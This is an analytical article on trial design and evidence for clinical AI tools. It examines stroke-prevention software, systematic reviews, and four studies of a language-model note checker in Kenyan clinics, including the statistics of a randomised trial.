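The adjusted hazard ratio at three months was 0.74 (interval 0.58 to 0.93). Disability, deaths from all causes and bleeding did not differ significantly. If the patients had been unrelated, the counts would give an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.85. The wider published interval implies a design effect of about 2.7, so the trial gave about as much information as one with 8,000 unrelated patients. The researchers had planned for this, calculating in their design paper (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II*) that they needed 21,689 patients to detect a 26% reduction, the same reduction they later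 found.

One emergency physician who rated the trial for JournalWise, a service that grades clinical papers, thought it slightly anomalous that disability stayed the same. Dilution explains this well enough, because most disability after a stroke comes from the stroke that brought the patient to hospital. If 20% of patients were disabled, and preventing one new event per 100 patients prevented disability in one patient per 200, the trial would have needed about 100,000 patients per group to detect the difference.

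The process figures are harder to reconcile with the benefit. Dividing the missed items of recommended care by the number of patients gives 0.65 per patient with the software and 0.76 without it, so the software group received about 11 more items per 100 patients. It also had one fewer vascular event per 100 patients. If the extra items explain that difference, about one in 11 prevented a stroke, heart attack or vascular death within three months, and hardly any preventive treatment works that well. Perhaps the software improved choices that the quality measure doesn't count, such as matching the drug to the cause of the stroke. Or the hospitals may have differed in other ways, including how they recorded events, since everyone knew which hospitals had the software. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' caution that differences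 in care patterns and later outpatient care might affect the findings.

Both trials enrolled many thousands of hospital patients who had a fair chance of a bad outcome soon. Only the stroke trial had the obvious third feature, a specific action. In both trials, the tool's output reached a doctor who could still change the patient's treatment. Even so, the Taiwanese trial of low heart function had a similar setting, size and death rate, and found no difference in deaths.

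A large sample does not by itself make an effect detectable. A British trial in the review by Ong and colleagues covered 1,553,175 people and gave some practices AI stethoscopes and training. New heart-failure diagnoses did not rise (rate ratio 0.94, interval 0.86 to 1.02). Presumably most of those people were never examined with one of the stethoscopes.

At the other extreme, a trial with 357 patients found a large difference. Doctors treated an irregular heart rhythm by destroying small areas of heart tissue, and in one group they also destroyed areas picked out by AI. After 12 months, the hazard ratio for recurrence was 0.30 with the extra treatment. An effect was easier to detect because recurrence is common and the software directly guided the treatment. But the trial compared AI-guided extra treatment with no extra treatment, so it can't show that the AI picked better areas than a doctor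 would have.

Ong and colleagues pooled the stroke trial with two trials of heart-scan software and found a risk ratio of 0.74 (0.58 to 0.96) for major cardiovascular events. They rate the certainty of this result as low. It adds less than it seems to, because the stroke trial supplied 736 of the 873 events and removing any one of the three trials makes the result non-significant.

### Follow-up and rare harms

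Follow-up has to last long enough for the harm that the tool might prevent to occur. Two weeks may be enough for a treated infection. Stroke prevention needs at least three months, and in GOLDEN BRIDGE II the gap between the groups was still widening after that, with 120 further events in the software group and 160 in the other group between months three and twelve. The benefit of blood-pressure control or cancer screening takes years to appear. The median follow-up in the trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed was six months.

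Longer follow-up can make a tool's effect harder to detect. In the example with 200 bad outcomes, suppose a team follows everyone for a year, and 800 more people are admitted for reasons unrelated to the visit. With the tool, the rate then falls from 10% to 9.9%, and the study needs 1.4 million patients per group instead of 300,000. It is better to set a main outcome that is measured soon after the visit and report later outcomes separately.

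Losing patients to follow-up is especially risky when the outcome is rare. If 2% of patients have a treatment failure and a team can't reach 5% of them, the missing patients could include several times as many failures as the tool prevents. Patients who have gone to another hospital are also the hardest to reach by phone, so it is worth arranging a link to hospital and death records before the trial starts.

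No realistic trial can measure very rare harms by comparing rates. Detecting a rise in deaths from 1 to 2 per 10,000 visits would take about 235,000 visits per group. Suppose a trial with 4,500 patients in each group has three deaths with the tool and six without it. The risk ratio is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 2.0. "No safety signal" would be a poor summary of this result, because the interval includes a doubling of deaths with the tool.

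The practical approach is to have independent clinicians review every death and unplanned admission, without knowing the patient's group if possible, and judge whether the decision at the visit contributed. They then check the log to see what the tool displayed. A separate safety committee sees the results during the trial and can stop it.

The team should also measure more common harms that follow from how the tool works. Zhang and colleagues counted bleeding because drugs that prevent strokes can cause it. For a tool that recommends more antibiotics, the equivalent would be side effects and repeat prescriptions. The reviews need to continue after adoption, because only then will the tool have enough users for very rare errors to appear.

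### What the reviews of AI trials count

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials published between 2018 and November 2023. Their median size was 359 patients, fewer than any row of the sample-size table requires. With 180 patients per group, a trial has 80% power to detect a fall in an outcome's frequency from 40% to about 26%. If the outcome affects 2% of patients, a trial of that size would probably miss the effect even if the tool prevented every case.

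Most of these trials could be small because they measured common outcomes. In 46 of the 86 (54%), the main outcome was diagnostic yield or performance, such as the share of colonoscopies that found a growth. Thirty-seven of the trials were in gastroenterology, and four research groups or companies ran 24 of those. When Lin and colleagues published their trial, Topol, one of the review's senior authors, wrote that no earlier trial had reducing deaths as its main aim.

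The review's often-quoted finding that 81% of trials had a favourable main outcome is suspiciously high, because trials with 80% power would be positive only 80% of the time even if every tool worked. Han and colleagues warn of likely publication bias, meaning that trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Some trials were also too small to reliably detect the effects they were looking for. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* (2026) cites an earlier review of 39 AI trials in which 18% were underpowered and another 21% didn't report a power calculation, yet 77% had positive results.

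A newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), found a slightly lower share of positive trials. It searched up to January 2026 and included 54 trials, 40 of them positive (74%). The two reviews had different rules, so the lower share doesn't show that tools are getting worse or that trials are being reported more honestly. The newer review included fewer trials over a longer period, and 22 of its 54 tested chatbots or similar software. In 12 trials, the comparison group got nothing or joined a waiting list, which makes it easier to show a benefit. The review also took account of each trial's published interpretation of its results when deciding whether the trial was positive.

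Reviews find less evidence of benefit when they look only at patient outcomes. Of the 31 cardiovascular trials that Ong and colleagues found, 22 (71%) reported a benefit on the main outcome, but only three used a hard event as that outcome. Among the ten primary-care studies that Jain and colleagues reviewed, neither of the two that measured outcomes important to patients found a benefit, and in one of them a measure of function in people with muscle and joint pain favoured usual care. In the nine studies of AI tools on medical wards and in similar settings that Taj and colleagues found, care processes improved consistently. Four of these studies reported fewer deaths, but three of the four were not randomised, and the other was the ECG trial by Lin and colleagues.

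### Must proof of patient benefit come before adoption?

Some researchers want AI tools to meet the standard for drugs. Digital Health Insights reports that one team argued in *JAMA* in 2024 that regulators should require evidence of "how patients feel, function, or survive" from randomised trials or studies of similar rigour. TechTarget's *Researchers Call for Outcome-Centric Approach to Health AI Regulation* adds that the team criticised the American government's executive order on AI for focusing on how developers work instead of whether patients benefit. The team accepted that process rules make sense in drug manufacturing, because following them is known to improve patient outcomes, but saw no such assurance for AI in healthcare. Taj and colleagues likewise want randomised trials at several centres, with patient outcomes as the main measure, before hospitals adopt these tools widely.

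One argument for accepting less is partly that trials take years. GOLDEN BRIDGE II began enrolling patients in January 2021. Its results appeared in 2024, at a conference and in the American Heart Association's *GOLDEN BRIDGE II Data Summary from ISC24*, and in a journal in March 2026. A vendor may replace a language model several times in that period. A general-purpose assistant also has no obvious main outcome to measure, since it may comment on a child's fever in one visit and a diabetic patient's feet in the next. On this view, a hospital should check that the tool reduces errors in care, then monitor it continuously and switch it off if it deteriorates. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI asks policymakers to treat continuous performance monitoring as a core part of deployment. Its example is a system that estimates how uncertain a radiology model is about a suspected brain bleed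 and warns the clinician when the model is very uncertain.

A warning like that can prevent a bad reading, but it doesn't show whether patients do better. Monitoring is also difficult. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement notes that most health systems lack the staff and money to track outcomes such as death or readmission, and that no ready-made software detects a drop in performance as it happens. So a hospital that skips the trial and promises to monitor the tool instead may be unable to do so.

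A tool that prevents 10 bad outcomes in 10,000 visits would prevent 1,000 a year in a network with a million annual visits. An ordinary trial would struggle to detect such a diluted effect, so a rule that requires proof from one would keep the tool out of use. Harm at the same rate would be just as hard to detect. Process measures would reveal it only if it came through a process the study measured. For example, a tool could reduce errors in notes while making clinicians slower to examine patients, and a study that measured only note errors would miss the harm.

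The American Heart Association's *How should we think about monitoring the effect of AI-based tools* leaves open how far the need to evaluate outcomes depends on where and how a hospital uses a tool. A reasonable answer is that the need depends on what earlier trials have established. If software gets heart-attack patients treated sooner, the measured time saved is good evidence of benefit. If it suggests diagnoses or drugs in situations where nobody has linked better-looking decisions to better health, a study should measure patient outcomes at least once for that type of tool.

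A large health system that is about to switch on a tool anyway can randomise its clinics and count deaths and admissions from its existing records, without needing research nurses and consent forms at every visit. The British stethoscope trial covered a million and a half people this way.

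## Worked example: four studies of one tool in Kenyan clinics

Between February 2024 and July 2025, researchers evaluated AI Consult, the language-model check in Penda Health's patient records, in four studies. In each one, clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, worked in the company's clinics in and around Nairobi, and an OpenAI model commented on their notes. The results differ mostly because the teams measured different things and either made different comparisons or made none.

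| Study | Version and dates | What the team examined | Comparison group | OpenAI's part, beyond making the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs and interviews | 1, February to September 2024 | 258,106 visits and 42 staff | None | No OpenAI authors |
| Safety review | 1, July to September 2024 | Records of 1,469 visits | None | No OpenAI authors |
| Quality-improvement study | 2, January to April 2025 | 39,849 visits, with doctors grading the notes of 5,666 | Clinicians without the tool | Funded the study and helped to analyse and write it |
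| Randomised trial | 2, April to July 2025 | 9,691 patients | Clinicians without the tool | Gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool |

### Why clinicians skipped the button

Version 1 commented on a visit only if the clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the system's logs with interviews and found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. They also complained of slow internet connections and of advice that didn't suit Kenya, such as recommending drugs they couldn't get. The model also mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

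A clinician who is wrongly confident about a familiar case won't press a button to ask for help, so Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically in version 2.

Interviews are good at finding a problem like that, but this study could not show whether the tool helped anyone. Clinicians turned to it for harder cases, so patients whose clinicians used it would probably have done worse than the others even if its advice was excellent. The ratings were also weak evidence. Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's answers and gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of those, but the review of the same version's advice doesn't support that level of approval.

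### Reading the advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of visits in which a clinician had pressed the button for advice. Thirty Kenyan doctors read the clinician's original note, the model's answer and the final note. They judged that 99% of the answers fitted local guidelines and that 3.4% contained something false. In one of these, the model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". The doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 answers (7.8%).

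Harmful advice ended up in the final note in 67 of those 115 cases (58%). When clinicians' own notes contained a risk, they removed it after helpful advice in only 22% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

That comparison is not entirely fair, because clinicians had to change something to benefit from helpful advice but could "follow" some harmful advice by doing nothing. The researchers reviewed the most serious harmful cases and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing an unsuitable test or drug that the clinician had already chosen. Clinicians left 62% of all notes unchanged, so if every harmful answer had endorsed the existing plan, about 62% of the harmful advice would have appeared in the final notes without anyone acting on it. A fair comparison would count only advice to change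 something.

Penda's follow-up found that none of the harmful advice had hurt a patient. With 67 cases, the true rate of harm when clinicians adopt such advice could still be as high as about 1 in 22. The review also covered only the tool's longest type of answer, which made up 15% of requests in the logs. Clinicians usually asked for the short summary. Without a comparison group, the review can't show whether care was safer with the tool than without it.

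### Coaching the clinicians and grading the notes

When Penda launched version 2, it gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues call the result a quality-improvement study, but chance decided who had the tool, so self-selection is not its main weakness. (The headline count is 39,849 visits, although the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579.)

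For the other clinicians, the software ran in the background with its alerts hidden, so Penda could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month the rates were nearly the same, at 35% to 40%, so clinicians who saw the warnings were mostly not acting on them. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached individuals, and told each clinician how their rate ranked against their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

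| Reduction in errors with the tool (95% interval) | First month | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The published headline figures come from the right-hand column, so they measure the tool and the coaching together. OpenAI described Penda's efforts to win clinicians over as crucial for uptake. Penda also sped up the software and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so the table can't be used to determine how much of the gain came from coaching. Still, a clinic that only installs the tool has no good reason to expect the larger figures.

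The high error rates are another reason for caution. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians would have to use the tool in 13.9 visits to avoid one treatment error. Combined with the 13% reduction, this means the graders found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, suggests that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit. The bias towards fuller notes, described earlier, could have inflated it too.

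Most patients said they felt better soon after the visit, with or without the tool. Eight days later, 4.3% of the patients Penda reached by phone in the group without the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% in the group with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only 39% of patients. Still, if graders see treatment errors in more than half of visits while about 96% of patients say they feel better, most of those errors can't have made much difference to early recovery.

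Patients who got a drug that the graders considered inappropriate were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who got only appropriate drugs (12.3%). A tool that reduces unnecessary antibiotic prescribing could therefore lead more patients to visit other clinics, and a study that counts such visits as harm would make the tool look harmful even though prescribing had improved.

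The hidden alerts raised an ethical problem. One patient died in each group, and AI Consult had produced red alerts for both. The patient in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician could not see the alerts. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen, seen early in the rollout, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Nobody can know whether a visible warning would have saved either patient. As in a silent trial, the team needs a plan for responding to dangerous hidden alerts, but here intervening would also make the two groups more alike.

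### The randomised trial

Enrolment in the trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the quality-improvement study ended. PATH, the health organisation that sponsored the trial, had announced it in March as a test of whether AI could reduce missed diagnoses and unnecessary repeat visits (PATH, 2025). The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. Research assistants asked patients for consent before the consultation, and patients didn't know which group their clinician was in. Other assistants, who also didn't know the clinician's group, phoned every patient on days 3 and 14 and called again daily if nobody answered. They lost track of only 90 of the 9,691 patients.

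The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death. Two doctors from a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve.

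The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. With a design effect of 1.5 and 10% of patients lost, the sample-size formula gives about 7,700 patients, so their target of 9,000 was more than enough to detect a drop of that size.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
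| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. For an outcome this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, so the interval runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. It narrowly excludes the halving that the trial was designed to detect, but is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

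Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited precision partly to failures being rarer than expected. But the comparison group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned. The assumption that proved wrong was that the tool would halve this rate. That was optimistic, because the tool's users had made only 13% fewer treatment errors, even on the graders' generous count, though the team had planned the trial before those results came out.

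### How the tool can look worse and better at once

The raw counts slightly favour the clinicians without the tool, with an odds ratio of 1.08, while the adjusted odds ratio is 0.77. Both can be correct calculations from the same data.

Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians, and the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at each clinic. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics have more treatment failures than others, because their patients are sicker or poorer or come back more readily, the group with more patients at those clinics will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

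Suppose there are only two clinics. Failures are four times as common at the first, and the tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 96 of 3,200 (3.0%) | 64 of 1,600 (4.0%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 32 of 3,200 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 108 of 4,800 (2.25%) | 96 of 4,800 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the tool at each clinic but worse with it overall, because two-thirds of the tool's patients are at the high-risk clinic and only one-third of the other patients are. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Giving both clinics equal weight in each group removes the imbalance. The failure rate is then about 1.9% with the tool and 2.5% without it, a reduction of about a quarter.

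Agweyu and colleagues don't explain their reversal, but an imbalance of this kind is the likely reason. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed. The model allows for these differences, which reduces the influence of any clinician who saw very many patients. If a few busy clinicians with the tool had high failure rates, they would raise the raw rate more than the adjusted one. A table of failures by clinic and group would show how much each mechanism contributed to the reversal.

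The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares patients within the same clinic, which removes confounding by the clinic's failure rate. But there were only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic, so the adjustment relies on rough estimates of each clinic's rate. A result that changes direction after adjustment is weaker evidence than one that points the same way before and after.

Two other results in the paper add little support for the tool. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but they come from a model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one, and does so strongly when a clinic has so few failures. The 14 clinics are therefore not 14 separate pieces of evidence. A further analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.72, but according to its footnote it also adjusted for the patient's diagnosis. The clinician records the diagnosis during the visit, and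 the tool is supposed to influence it, so adjusting for it can distort the estimate of the tool's effect.

### Better notes, unchanged prescribing

The panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool were more likely to get a better rating for an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36), the treatment plan (1.71) and a comprehensive note (1.68). The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on these ratings.

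What clinicians prescribed and diagnosed gives no sign of the same improvement:

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate antibiotic decision in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
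| Diagnosis of malnutrition in assessed young children | 49 of 130 (38%) | 43 of 120 (36%) | 0.91 (0.50 to 1.64) |
| Identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 1,447 of 2,904 (50%) | 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.98) |

Most of these intervals are wide, so the study could have missed a real improvement in one or two outcomes. The only clear difference is that clinicians with the tool identified fewer people at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool may have recognised some of these people as already having diabetes. But the number who got a diagnosis was almost the same in both groups (32 and 33), which gives that idea little support. With this many outcomes and no correction for multiple testing, chance is a reasonable explanation.

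The record system let clinicians copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may sometimes have been grading text written by the model. That would raise the ratings without changing the care the patient received.

The red alert results are consistent with the tool having a partial effect. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time.

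The panel saw only the record, and clinicians may have had unrecorded reasons for not following the advice. Even so, much sound advice seems to have gone unused. It would help to know which parts clinicians followed, because they could have improved their notes by adding a missing blood pressure reading while still prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic.

### Leaks between the groups and missing patients

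Some contamination was small enough to ignore. A configuration error gave a few clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 of that group's visits, or about 1%. Clinicians with and without the tool also worked in the same clinics, so those with it could pass on what they had learned. In the quality-improvement study, one clinician wrote of "a ripple effect on non users of AI". But clinicians without the tool triggered hidden red alerts at the same rate throughout that study, which suggests this effect was weak.

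The comparison group may have been contaminated more seriously before the trial started. About half of Penda's clinicians had just spent eleven weeks with version 2, and by the end they were triggering fewer red alerts on their first attempt (35% of visits, down from 45%). If the trial's randomization was independent of the earlier one, about half of its comparison group had recently lost the tool and may have kept some of those habits. The trial would then have compared clinicians who had the tool with a group partly trained by version 2, and so underestimated the tool's benefit.

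Agweyu and colleagues label the main analysis "intention to treat", but it leaves out some patients of randomised clinicians, including 306 who saw clinicians from both groups and 254 who saw two clinicians from the same group. The 254 posed no risk of contamination, so there was little reason to drop them. According to the paper's methods section, patients with clinicians from both groups stayed in the main analysis, but the flow diagram shows them excluded before it.

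The team also lost 61 patients to follow-up in the tool group and 29 in the comparison group. These numbers are small, but so is the number of treatment failures, which means the missing patients could affect the comparison. If one in five of them had a treatment failure, the tool group would have about 12 more failures and the comparison group about 6 more.

### Time, money and OpenAI

Korom and colleagues found that the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. In the trial, the median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups, although times overall were very slightly longer with the tool. The two studies may have timed different parts of a visit. The trial also offered no incentives to use the tool, and clinicians who partly follow an alert spend less time on it than clinicians whose managers track every unresolved alert.

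Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient in the trial. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool (interval 4 to 25 cents), perhaps because clinicians chose cheaper drugs. Over Penda's 400,000 visits a year, a net saving of 11 cents would come to $44,000, before the cost of building, hosting and supporting the software. But if visits took 3.4 minutes longer, clinicians would need about 22,700 extra hours a year, and the saving would come to about $2 for each of those hours. Whether the tool saves money depends mostly on how much time it adds to visits, and the two studies' estimates of that differ.

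OpenAI was most involved in the study with the most favourable result, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But its involvement is unlikely to explain the better ratings, because the trial's panel of Kenyan doctors, whom OpenAI did not choose, also preferred the notes written with the tool. OpenAI had no part in designing, analysing or publishing the trial, though two of the trial's authors work for Penda and hold stock options in it. A better question for both studies is whether ratings of notes were the right thing to measure.

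### Why the trial stopped, and what a new one would change

After the first meeting of the trial's safety board, PATH asked two outside academics how many more patients the trial would need if it added deaths and hospital admissions as a second main outcome. Their simulations gave a figure above 100,000, and the organisations involved decided this was too many. The sample-size table in the previous section also suggests that measuring these outcomes would require a very large trial.

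More patients from the same clinicians would not have settled the question of treatment failure either. The width of the trial's confidence interval implies a design effect of about 1.4 with 91 patients per clinician, and so an intracluster correlation of about 0.005. At that correlation, a trial with 103 clinicians can never provide more statistical information than about 22,000 unrelated patients would, however long it runs. Detecting a one-fifth drop in treatment failure from 2% takes about 34,600 unrelated patients.

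A new trial would therefore need more clinicians or higher-risk patients. With 400 clinicians seeing 145 patients each, 58,000 patients would be enough. That would mean recruiting beyond Penda, which would also show whether the tool works in public and rural clinics without Penda's regular audits. Alternatively, the team could enrol only patients who are more likely to do badly, such as infants with a fever or adults with abnormal vital signs on arrival. If 6% of them had a treatment failure and the tool prevented a fifth of those failures, about 22,500 patients from the original 103 clinicians would be enough. The team would have to define this group using what staff record before the clinician sees the patient, since the tool can affect anything recorded later.

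The random draw should take place within each clinic, as it did in the quality-improvement study, and separately for clinicians who have used the tool before and those who haven't. Patient numbers would still differ, so the report should give failures by clinic and group. Patients who see a second clinician should stay in the first clinician's group.

The outcome measure needs the most improvement. Return visits can count against a clinician who rightly withholds an antibiotic, and 14 days is too short to capture some of the benefits clinicians describe. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. An alert about his heart rate led the clinical officer to listen to his chest, where she heard a sign of a possible heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. She sent him to a specialist. One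 story can't show how often this happens, but if she had sent him home, the trial might well have recorded no treatment failure.

A new trial could keep treatment failure as its main outcome but count a return visit as a failure only if the patient had got worse or still needed treatment. For malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, staff could offer laboratory tests by a fixed rule, as in the Kano study. For patients with high blood pressure, they could measure it again after six months. For rarer conditions like the boy's, the team could list the diagnoses in advance and search hospital records a year later.

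The new trial should also test the coaching. Half of the clinicians with the tool, chosen at random, would get Penda's champions and personal feedback, and the rest would get only the software. The trial could then compare how often the two groups leave a red alert unresolved. This would take very few patients, since that rate halved in Penda's clinics, while comparing treatment failures would take far more than the trial could enrol.
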